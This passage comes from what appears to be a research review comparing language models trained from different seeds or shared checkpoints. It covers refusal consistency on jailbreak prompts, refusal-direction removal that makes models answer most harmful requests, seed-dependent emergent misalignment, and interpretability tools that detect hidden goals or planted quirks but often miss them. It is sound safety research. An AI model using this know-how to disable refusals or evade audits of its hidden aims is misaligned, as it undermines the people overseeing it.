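which is 0 if the twins agree completely. Suppose only "tea" and "coffee" are possible and the first twin gives each 50%. If the second gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02, and if it gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text, for Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and five seeds of each. They did so at checkpoints throughout training and found four phases:

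| Training steps | What happens to the twins' predictions |
|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | All models give every token nearly the same probability, so the twins agree closely |
| 16 to 256 | The twins become more alike as each learns how common every token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | The twins grow apart as they begin to use the preceding text |
| From 2,000 | The twins slowly become more alike again |

The models' predictions improved throughout training, including the third phase. Twins can improve and grow apart at the same time. Suppose a word has a 60% chance of coming next and both twins start by giving it 1%, its overall frequency. If one later gives it 20% and the other 45%, both have become more accurate, but they now disagree. The last phase began at about the time when the models became better at using earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues link to induction heads. Fehlauer and colleagues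 suggest that these heads also stabilise training, but the only evidence is that the two events coincide.

Larger models became alike again faster, while the smallest hardly did so and ended training about as far apart as they had started. These results are averages, and similarity varied widely between tokens. Twins agreed well on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the" and "she", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. Twins may therefore be alike on ordinary text and still differ in rarer behaviour, such as which harmful requests they refuse.

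Twin models can differ little in average quality and still make different predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes an experiment with 300-million-parameter models that varied only the initial weights, only the data order, or both, with five models for each case. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 with new weights, 0.0072 with a new order and 0.0082 with both, so either change alone produced most of the variation. Averaging the predictions of several such models improved them, which would not have happened if the models had made identical predictions. Again, either change alone gave most of the benefit.

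Larger models also have similar overall scores but differ in the details. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But they differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar, and an extra stage of training helped some seeds and hurt others.

In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab extended the comparison of probabilities to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained variants that differed in initial weights, data order or the part of the data they saw. The variants gave different probabilities but became more alike over the course of training, as the Pythia models did in their last phase. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a shorter stretch of this trend, and their largest model was about a quarter of the size.

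### Whether twins become more alike with size

Huh and colleagues expect models to become more alike as they get larger. The evidence from twin models supports this for their outputs, but not for the internal parts that produce those outputs.

| What researchers compared | Twins | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons (Gurnee and colleagues) | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 160M | Fewer matches in the larger GPT-2, but Pythia 160M breaks the pattern |
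| Attention heads (Bali and colleagues) | 7 to 124 million parameters | Middle layers match less well in deeper models |
| Output probabilities (Fehlauer and colleagues) | 14 to 410 million parameters | Larger twins become alike again faster |
| Output probabilities (Smith and colleagues) | 1.7 billion parameters | Only one size |

The neuron results are the least clear. Pythia 160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, but its share of universal neurons is about as low as that of the much larger GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues thought the share might fall as models get larger but left the question open.

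The opposite trends in outputs and heads are compatible. All the twins learn from the same text, so the better they predict it, the closer their probabilities must be to the text's and to one another's. Training puts no comparable pressure on their heads to match, and a larger network has more ways to divide a job among its parts. Rivière and Trott found signs of such sharing. Pythia 410M has 16 times as many heads as Pythia 14M, and removing the heads that seemed to resolve word meanings reduced its performance about 30 times less. If several heads share a job, their exact roles can vary between twins with little effect on the output, and a method that pairs heads one by one will find fewer matches. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it across seeds of the larger model.

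Existing circuit comparisons of models with billions of parameters cover related models rather than twins. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, intervened on the internals of models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters to find the parts responsible for comparing two numbers. Models of different sizes in the Qwen family used very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant information into the residual stream. In models from other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread across many components.

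Models in one family usually share more of their design and training than models from different developers, so the result suggests that shared design and training matter more for this circuit than size does. It also gives some reason to expect that two seeds of one Qwen model would use the same circuit, since a new seed is a smaller change than a new size. But the heads that Rivière and Trott studied appeared in different layers when only the seed changed, so this still needs to be tested.

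None of these studies compares neurons, heads or circuits between twins with more than 410 million parameters, probably because of the compute required. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* used about 1.07 trillion tokens with mostly one run per configuration, and the researchers had enough compute for extra seeds in only one configuration. Bali and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues also say they used small models because of the expense. For larger twins, Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing neurons only between layers at similar depth, where they found most of the best matches in their own models. This would reduce the compute needed for the comparison, but not for training the twins.

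## How far twins and siblings agree on which harmful requests to refuse

Training pushes twins towards the same predictions on their training text, even if different heads produce those predictions. It does much less to make them agree on inputs that the training data leave open. The two XOR networks, for example, gave the same answer on every training input but different answers at (½, ½). To learn how idiosyncratic each run is, researchers should therefore test behaviour that the data do not settle. Refusal is one such behaviour, because safety training can include only a small sample of the harmful requests a model will receive.

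### Equal scores, different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned an early language model called BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models started from the same pretrained weights, so they were siblings. Their accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

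*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models. One group used the grammar of the sentences, and the other mostly checked whether the sentences shared words. The paper cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate basins (regions of weights with low error). Both rules fit the fine-tuning data about equally well, so which one a model learned depended on chance.

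The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in other ways. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats underspecification as the degree to which the solution to a learning problem is not unique.

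In language models, average benchmark scores usually vary little with the seed. *ReScraper* (2026) reports an average score of 0.154 and a standard deviation of 0.004 for five runs of a 400-million-parameter model. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammar test and training set-up. With accuracy converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.020 in the median case, but by at least 0.160 in a tenth of the cases.

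The variation between training runs is sometimes big enough to mislead researchers. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that changing the initial weights or the data order can change a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2 to 4%, as much as many reported improvements. Runs that share most of their training vary less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that repeating the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's pretraining with three different sets of data gave average scores of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6.

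Average scores don't show whether two models fail on the same questions. Twins that each get 80% right might miss the same fifth of a test or almost entirely different fifths, so researchers have to compare them prompt by prompt.

### A refusal profile for each of 150 models

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for refusals. They used DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs that covers 25 data recipes, each a source of text with rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe they took three 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens with a different seed. They then ran the same safety post-training twice on each model, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

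The team tested each model on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful request past a model's safety training. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt, and another model, WildGuard, judged whether each was a refusal. If a model refused 15 times out of 20, its failure rate on that prompt was 0.25. A model's refusal profile is the list of its failure rates on all the prompts. The correlation between two profiles measures whether the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

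Even two identical models would have slightly different profiles, because a language model picks its words partly at random and 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. Ordinary benchmark scores vary for the same reason. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics test varied by up to 15 percentage points when the same models were sampled repeatedly.

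Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise with a method that Spearman published in 1904. They computed two profiles for each model, one from its odd-numbered responses and one from its even-numbered responses. If these two profiles correlate at h, the reliability of the full profile is

ρ = 2h/(1 + h).

The corrected correlation between models a and b is their raw correlation r divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

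r/√(ρₐρ_b).

In twelve models from one data recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945. The raw correlation was 0.930 for siblings and 0.767 for twins, and dividing by 0.945 gives corrected correlations of 0.98 and 0.81. To check the correction, the team compared each model with a second version post-trained from the same seeds, where the only change was how the computation was split between GPUs. These near-copies should correlate almost perfectly, and their average corrected correlation was 0.9999.

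### Siblings, twins and models trained on different data

Across all 25 recipes, siblings agreed almost perfectly, and twins agreed only slightly better than models trained on different data.

| Measure | Siblings | Twins | Different data and seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation between profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Failure rate on the prompts where the other model fails most, relative to that model's own rate | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
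| Chance of failing at least 90% of the time on a prompt where the other model does | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.173, about five times as much as sharing a data recipe (0.032). Siblings agreed more closely than twins in every recipe, by 0.145 to 0.209. The gap was similar for models with 300 million parameters (0.211) and 150 million (0.204). Based on the squared correlations, a sibling's profile accounts for about 97% of the variation in a model's failure rates, a twin's for 66%, and that of a model trained on different data for 61%.

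A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the second row of the table shows that the prompts that work best on one model work nearly as well on its twin. Much of this agreement arises because nearly every model refuses the plainest requests and fails on the strongest jailbreaks. In one part of the test, each prompt combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 attack templates. Chang and colleagues estimated how hard each request and each template was for each model and subtracted both effects. The difference between siblings and twins then grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so twins differ most in how they respond to particular combinations of request and template.

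Twins also agreed more on plain harmful requests, which made no attempt to get past the safety training, than on jailbreaks. The correlations were 0.892 and 0.811 for the same twelve models. Underspecification would lead to this pattern if safety training constrains responses to plain requests more than responses to jailbreaks. However, the two correlations are not strictly comparable, because they also depend on how widely failure rates vary within each set of prompts.

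These differences matter to anyone who tests only one model. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on its sibling in 67% of pairs, but on its twin in 27%. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a sibling 2.2% of the time and on a twin 25.3% of the time.

A profile is specific enough to identify the run that produced it. Chang and colleagues used one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and correctly matched all 75 of the other models to their runs by correlation. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they matched an average of 98% correctly. Identifying a model's data recipe was much harder when the references did not include its run. They succeeded for 24 of 50 models, compared with the 2 expected from random guessing. They tested only models with the same kind of post-training, so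 they do not know whether the method would work after different fine-tuning.

The data recipe affects how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. It accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. One model is still a poor guide to its recipe. When the team compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order given by the recipes' six-model averages.

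### Repeating a run from its own seed

Siblings share both a pretraining run and its seed. To separate the effects of the two, Chang and colleagues compared one of the 1-billion-parameter models with its two same-seed reruns. Hardware and software effects made same-seed runs diverge immediately. In a short test of three such runs, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed after one training step, by a few millionths of their size, and the difference reached about 2% after 100 steps. After 2,500 of 69,369 steps, the full rerun was already 86% as far from the original as two runs with different seeds were from each other, and by the end it was 94% as far.

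After post-training, the original and its two reruns had an average pairwise correlation of 0.844. Twins from the same recipe had 0.814 and siblings 0.985, so sharing a seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between twins and siblings. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because reruns agreed less than twins on harmless prompts (0.819 against 0.851). The reruns also all repeat a single seed, and the correlation varied from 0.793 to 0.833 among the three possible pairs of ordinary twin runs.

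The team also trained two models from two earlier runs, each with the initial weights of one run and the data order of the other. The average correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared only the initial weights, 0.822 between runs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. Each average covers only two pairs of runs, and individual pairs ranged from 0.793 to 0.851, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The results do rule out an effect close in size to the agreement between siblings, so that agreement must come from sharing one trained network.

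The choice of optimizer may help explain why shared initial weights have so little effect. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers whose initial weights differed in scale. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracies differed by up to 26.5 percentage points, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. With Adam, the gap was 4.3 points. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant. The comparison is loose, though, because Das and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights rather than the seed, and their networks were small.

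### How far the judge and the models can be trusted

WildGuard counts too many responses as failures. Two of the researchers labelled 383 responses from the 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels. They labelled 30% as failures, while WildGuard labelled 55%. WildGuard missed almost none of the failures they found, but only 53% of the responses it flagged were failures by their labels. When Chang and colleagues corrected for WildGuard's errors, the average failure rate on jailbreaks fell from 52.8% to 27.8%.

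Siblings often write nearly the same response, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. An error rate that is the same for every prompt would not change a correlation, but these shared mistakes could. To check, the two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models. Siblings correlated more strongly than twins by 0.156 under the human labels and by 0.203 under WildGuard's. Neither figure is corrected for sampling noise, and the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294. The difference between siblings and twins in these four models therefore appears with or without the judge, but its size is uncertain, and the judge's labels may overstate it.

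All the pretraining runs come from the DataDecide collection, and all the models went through the same two stages of post-training. The result held when other public data replaced the safety data, with a difference of 0.178 between siblings and twins. It may not hold for the much larger models now in use, which also go through more extensive safety training. Testing this would take a lot of compute, and Chang and colleagues cite ten runs with 7 billion parameters that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

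### The refusal signal inside the models

Twins might refuse different prompts because they have different refusal mechanisms, or because the same mechanism responds to different prompts. Chang and colleagues examined this in the twelve models from one recipe, using each model's refusal direction, the kind that Armstrong and colleagues transferred between models. Removing this direction from a model's activations raised the share of plainly harmful requests that it answered from 26% to 94% on average, so the direction plays a large part in refusal.

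The refusal directions of siblings had an average cosine of 0.947, and those of twins −0.021, which is what unrelated directions would have. To test whether twins differ mainly in coordinates, the team fitted a Procrustes rotation between their activations and removed the twin's refusal direction instead of the model's own. This had almost no effect without the rotation, but with it the effect averaged 90% of what removing the model's own direction achieved. A rotation fitted on mismatched prompts gave only 4%. A sibling's direction was fully effective without any rotation.

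This is good evidence that researchers can transfer a refusal direction between twins, but weaker evidence that the twins share it, because the texts used to fit the rotation included harmful and harmless instructions, as did those used by Armstrong and colleagues. About half of the activations also came from formatting tokens that appear in every prompt. Without those activations, the rotated direction's cosine with the target model's own refusal direction fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 in the models built on one of the three runs.

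Twins also differ in a way that no rotation can remove. A prompt's projection is the dot product of its activation with the refusal direction, which measures how strongly the prompt registers as something to refuse. Since rotations leave dot products unchanged, twins that differed only in coordinates would have the same projection on every prompt. At the layer the team had fixed in advance, projections correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 between siblings but only 0.42 to 0.67 between twins.

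To test whether these differences matter, the team changed the projections while the models generated responses. On each prompt, they set one model's projection to the value it had in a twin, after adjusting for the two models' different averages and spreads. They then measured how far the edited model's refusal profile had moved towards the twin's:

closure = [r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, S) − r(M, O)].

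M is the original model, M′ the edited one, O the twin, S a sibling of M, and r the corrected correlation. If an edit raises the correlation with the twin from 0.82 to 0.90, and siblings correlate at 0.98, the edit closes 0.08 of a 0.16 gap, so the closure is one half.

Closure averaged 0.49 over twelve ordered pairs and ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. When the team gave the twin's values to the wrong prompts, the edited model moved away from the twin, so the effect depended on each prompt getting its own value. The edit worked at a late layer, at the last token of the prompt and during the response. In three pairs, the same edit at the layer fixed in advance had almost no effect on average.

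Twins therefore seem to have a comparable refusal signal, and about half of the difference in their refusals comes from how strongly each prompt activates it. The source of the other half is unknown. The experiment changed only one number per prompt and covered one data recipe, so the share might differ for other recipes.

### When later training makes siblings differ

The siblings of Chang and colleagues may be so alike because their post-training differed only in the order of the examples. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, which each received a new output layer with random weights, diverged much more and behaved very differently from one another on the reversed sentences. In a 2021 comparison of BERT-type models by Zhong, Ghosh, Klein and Steinhardt, which Chang and colleagues cite, a new fine-tuning seed changed predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. Chang and colleagues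 found the reverse for refusals.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that changed only the fine-tuning seed, which set the initial values of some added weights and the order of the data. Results varied by about twice the ±3.4 percentage points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. According to Chang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their last 1% of tokens refused differently after identical post-training.

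A more serious example is emergent misalignment, in which models that learn a narrow bad habit in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code, then behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison. Each model completed 240 neutrally worded sentences three times, and another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The size of the effect is how far the insecure-code model scored below the secure-code model.

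| Model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed, and the rest with neither. The fine-tuning seed can therefore determine whether training on a narrow bad task leads to broad misbehaviour, even when two models start from identical weights.

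The evidence for this is less clear than the count suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's effect of 1.34 with the first seed was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's smaller effect of 1.02 was, so some of the apparent disagreement between seeds may be measurement noise. The effect was also larger with the second seed in all five models. If the seeds acted independently on each model, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of the same seed giving the larger effect in all five. Something the seed set identically for every model, such as the order of the examples, may have contributed.

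The seeds also differed in when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models throughout fine-tuning, which took about 40 steps. The last saved version of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came from step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came from step 8 with both seeds. Most models had nearly mastered the coding task by then, so a sibling that stops training slightly earlier can have nearly the same skill without the broader misalignment.

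The model's starting point also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. This fits the strong influence of the pretraining run on refusals. But some questions may get worse answers from any model, and the activations could reflect which questions those are rather than anything particular to the run. Comparing twins could separate these explanations, but Schreiber and Goldstein compared only siblings. Whether misaligned siblings use the same internal circuit is a separate question.

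## Whether shared ancestry makes a sibling's goals readable

If misaligned siblings use the same circuit, a researcher who has found it in one knows where to look in the others. This would be most useful for identifying goals. Anyone can learn which requests a model refuses by sending it requests, but a model could pursue a goal for a long time without stating it. Siblings look like the easiest case for identifying such a goal from a model's internals, because they begin their later training with identical weights.

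### Trust by inspection

Some people have proposed that AI systems could come to trust one another by inspecting each other's source code or weights, which humans can't do with each other's minds. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who could see how the other decides could cooperate only with partners who will cooperate in return.

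Proponents argue that it is possible to find out what program a machine is running. An inspector could copy the machine's memory, reconstruct the program and prove that it will keep a promise. Even without a proof, they argue, examining the program would help, much as a brain scan that revealed thoughts would help two people decide whether to trust each other. The inspector doesn't have to be cleverer than the other party, because inspection only has to make cheating hard enough that honesty is the better choice, as airport security does with smuggling.

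Sceptics reply that a trained network is very different from a program that somebody wrote. Yip and colleagues derived a guarantee from the weights alone for one layer of a small network that adds numbers, and even that guarantee was loose. If the only sure way to predict a large network is to run it on every input it might receive, the inspector needs far more computing power than the system it inspects, so two systems with similar computing power could not check each other.

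The displayed weights may also not be the ones in use. An inspector can use logs that match those weights to confirm that this network ran, but not to rule out that something else ran beside it. One suggested remedy is to use up the other party's spare computing power by demanding a hard calculation whose answer is easy to check. The inspector would then need to know how much hardware the other party has and how fast that hardware can do the calculation.

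Interpretability research can show how much an examiner would learn from the weights a machine is running, but not which weights those are. To look for hidden goals, the examiner needs a tool that works on that particular model and finds such goals often enough that finding none is evidence that the model has none.

### Putting a sibling's activations into words

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Near the start of the oracle, at each placeholder, the method adds an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

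h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle might be asked whether a text is positive or which word the target model is hiding. It learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Each oracle starts as a copy of a chat model and learns from that model's activations, so it is a sibling of every fine-tuned version of the model. The team applied the oracles to such versions without further training. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave users hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, the team fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from only the words "My name is" and a name.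 Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The answers were in the weights and not in the text, so a tool built on one model can read some information from its siblings.

The oracle recovers only part of what the fine-tuned models know, though. The models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty.

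A test more closely related to goals used models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and an auditing agent used its answers to guess what had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, the score for naming the subject of the fine-tuning. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so there may have been little else to notice.

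Natural-language autoencoders need no questions or labels. One network describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstructions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took autoencoders trained on four chat models and tested them on fine-tuned versions of those models, including 20 secret-word models for each. They measured the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions captured.

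For Qwen2.5 7B, the share was about 0.1 higher on the secret-word models than on the original. For two Gemma 3 models, it changed by less than 0.05 on average. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell by 0.31 on prompts about the secret and by 0.08 on neutral prompts. However, it had started higher and still ended near the level the Qwen autoencoder reached on its original model.

Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same pretraining run as Qwen2.5 7B but was then trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. The autoencoder was useless on this sibling. How far two models have diverged evidently matters as much as their shared ancestry.

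Blasi Núñez and colleagues also had the autoencoders describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, often at tokens before the user's message, so the model did not have to say anything first. Extra training on such differences raised the Qwen autoencoder's rate of naming the word in unseen models from 9.2% to 35.8%, but raised the Gemma 3 12B autoencoder's rate only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

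### Oracles that learn to miss a secret

A reader might expect to do better with an oracle trained on the very model it wants to read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of the original model or of one of these versions. For versions that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, the results were:

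| The oracle learned from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A version that hides a different word | 71% |
| A version that hides the same word | 35% |

The blind spot depended on the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A simple classifier could still find the hidden word in the oracle's activations, and Bersia and Gaintseva partly restored the answer by undoing the oracle's training in a few of its middle layers. The oracle still represented the word but had learned not to output it, probably because the word left a trace in every activation the oracle was trained on, while the training questions were about other things.

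This is a problem for a model used to read its siblings. If it shares a hidden aim with one of them, and its reading tool was trained on its own activations, the aim would have been present throughout that training, and the tool might not report it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested words rather than aims, on a single base model. The gap was smaller for versions trained to refuse all questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

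### Sixty-one models with planted quirks

Secret-word models are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known odd behaviour. Researchers make most model organisms by briefly fine-tuning a model on data about that one behaviour, which might leave an unusually clear trace. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much a tool's success depends on how researchers plant the behaviour in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

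They trained each of 61 models, based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to have one of three quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They planted each quirk in seven ways. Six of these used chat transcripts that show the quirk, documents such as news articles that work it in, or pairs of responses in which the preferred one shows it, with each kind of data used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they worked the quirk into the preference data of OLMo's own post-training, so that the model would learn it along with everything else.

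A model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to read for that reason alone, so the team adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the rate for the model that learned the quirk in post-training, except for a few that were slightly lower. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in an average of 0.14% of responses.

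Szablewski and colleagues then tried four tools, using prompts unrelated to the quirk:

- Activation oracles answered questions about the activations, and another language model guessed the quirk from the answers.
- Steering added the average difference between the model and its ancestor to the activations while the model wrote, and a language model guessed the quirk from the text.
- The logit lens converted that difference into the tokens it makes more likely.
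- The Jacobian lens did the same with a correction for how representations change from layer to layer.

Scores varied widely among models that showed the same quirk equally often. No method of planting quirks consistently made them the easiest to read, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracles clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two and no different in four. The most consistent finding was that quirks from post-training were hard to read. With oracles and steering, models given their quirks in post-training scored lowest or second-lowest for nearly every quirk and base model.

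In contrast, the order of the training data hardly mattered. The team trained each OLMo model with the cake quirk three times, changing only the order, and the scores within almost every group of three were close. This suggests that a tool that works on one sibling will work about as well on another that learned the same thing in the same way. But the cake quirk was hard to read in general, and scores near the bottom have little room to differ. The team lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other quirks.

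Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 further models by distillation, in which a student learns from the answers of a teacher that has the quirk. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and Gemma teachers with OLMo students. The oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models and in 16.3% of attempts on the students of trained teachers. They suggest that planted training data often has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, whereas a student learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary prose.

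All of these figures come from comparing a model with its ancestor, the checkpoint from which its later training branched off. The tools generally did worse without a reference model. A model reading its sibling may not have that checkpoint, but it could use itself as the reference. The team tested a similar case by comparing each model with a sibling that had the same ordinary post-training, but in a different data order and without the quirk. Oracles and steering often gave similar results whether the reference was the sibling or the ancestor, but the logit lens gave quite different results.

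A sibling can thus replace the ancestor for some tools, but comparing the reader with a sibling can hide an aim that a comparison with the ancestor might reveal. If the reader and its sibling both acquired the same aim after diverging from their ancestor, subtracting one model's activations from the other's would remove the evidence of it.

### What finding nothing is worth

How much should a reader relax if the tool finds no hidden aim? Suppose that half of 1,000 siblings have one, and that the tool never reports an aim that isn't there. With a detection rate of 16.3%, it finds about 82 of the 500 and misses 418. A reader whose tool has found nothing is then dealing with one of 918 siblings, of which 418 have a hidden aim. The probability has dropped from 50% to about 46%. In general, for a detection rate d and even odds at the start, it drops to

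(1 − d)/(2 − d).

The table applies this to the oracle results of Szablewski and colleagues.

| Models | Oracle finds the quirk | Probability of a quirk if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% | 37% |
| Directly trained, quirk worked into post-training | 10.8% | 47% |
| Distilled, all trained teachers | 16.3% | 46% |
| Distilled, teacher learned from transcripts | 28.9% | 42% |
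| Distilled, teacher learned from documents | 21.7% | 44% |
| Distilled, teacher learned from preference pairs | 5.6% | 49% |

A tool would have to find about 95% of hidden aims to bring the probability down to 5%. Trying again helps only if a new attempt can succeed where the last one failed. Ten independent attempts at 16.3% would reduce the probability to 14%. If the tool instead always succeeds on some models and always fails on others, ten attempts give no more information than one. The large gaps between training methods suggest that some models are much harder to read than others, so repeated attempts probably help, but less than independent ones would.

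The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. In these experiments, a judge that knew the quirk decided whether a guess was right. The team found very few accidental hits when it applied the judge for one quirk to models with another. But a reader in the real world has no such judge, only a list of guesses from an oracle that always answers. If the tool also raised a false alarm on 5% of harmless siblings, a detection rate of 16.3% would mean about one alarm in four was false.

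### A circuit that misaligned siblings share

Shared ancestry might still help a reader by determining where in the network to look. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. All three siblings gave misaligned answers on other subjects. For each sibling, they computed the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned responses. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original's activations in that direction.

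Three heads were in the top five for all three siblings. All the top heads were in six layers, which have 96 heads in total. If each top five were drawn at random from those 96, all three lists would have at least one head in common only about once in 70 times.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each sibling's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model, and used a language model to judge the answers.

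| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable. When the team replaced the output of the three shared heads in one sibling with the output of the same heads in another, the replacement recovered between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned responses.

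These experiments used only nine prompts, and the misaligned and aligned responses that defined the directions all came from the medical model. More than half of that model's misaligned answers remained after the replacement, so the five heads are only part of the mechanism. Still, siblings have an advantage over twins, because all three siblings inherited the same heads from one parent and fine-tuning on different subjects changed some of the same ones. Twins don't share a trained parent, and the head that Rivière and Trott followed through training formed in different layers when only the seed changed. There is therefore little reason to expect a twin to have the equivalent of these three heads in the same place.

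### Traits that pass between siblings unseen

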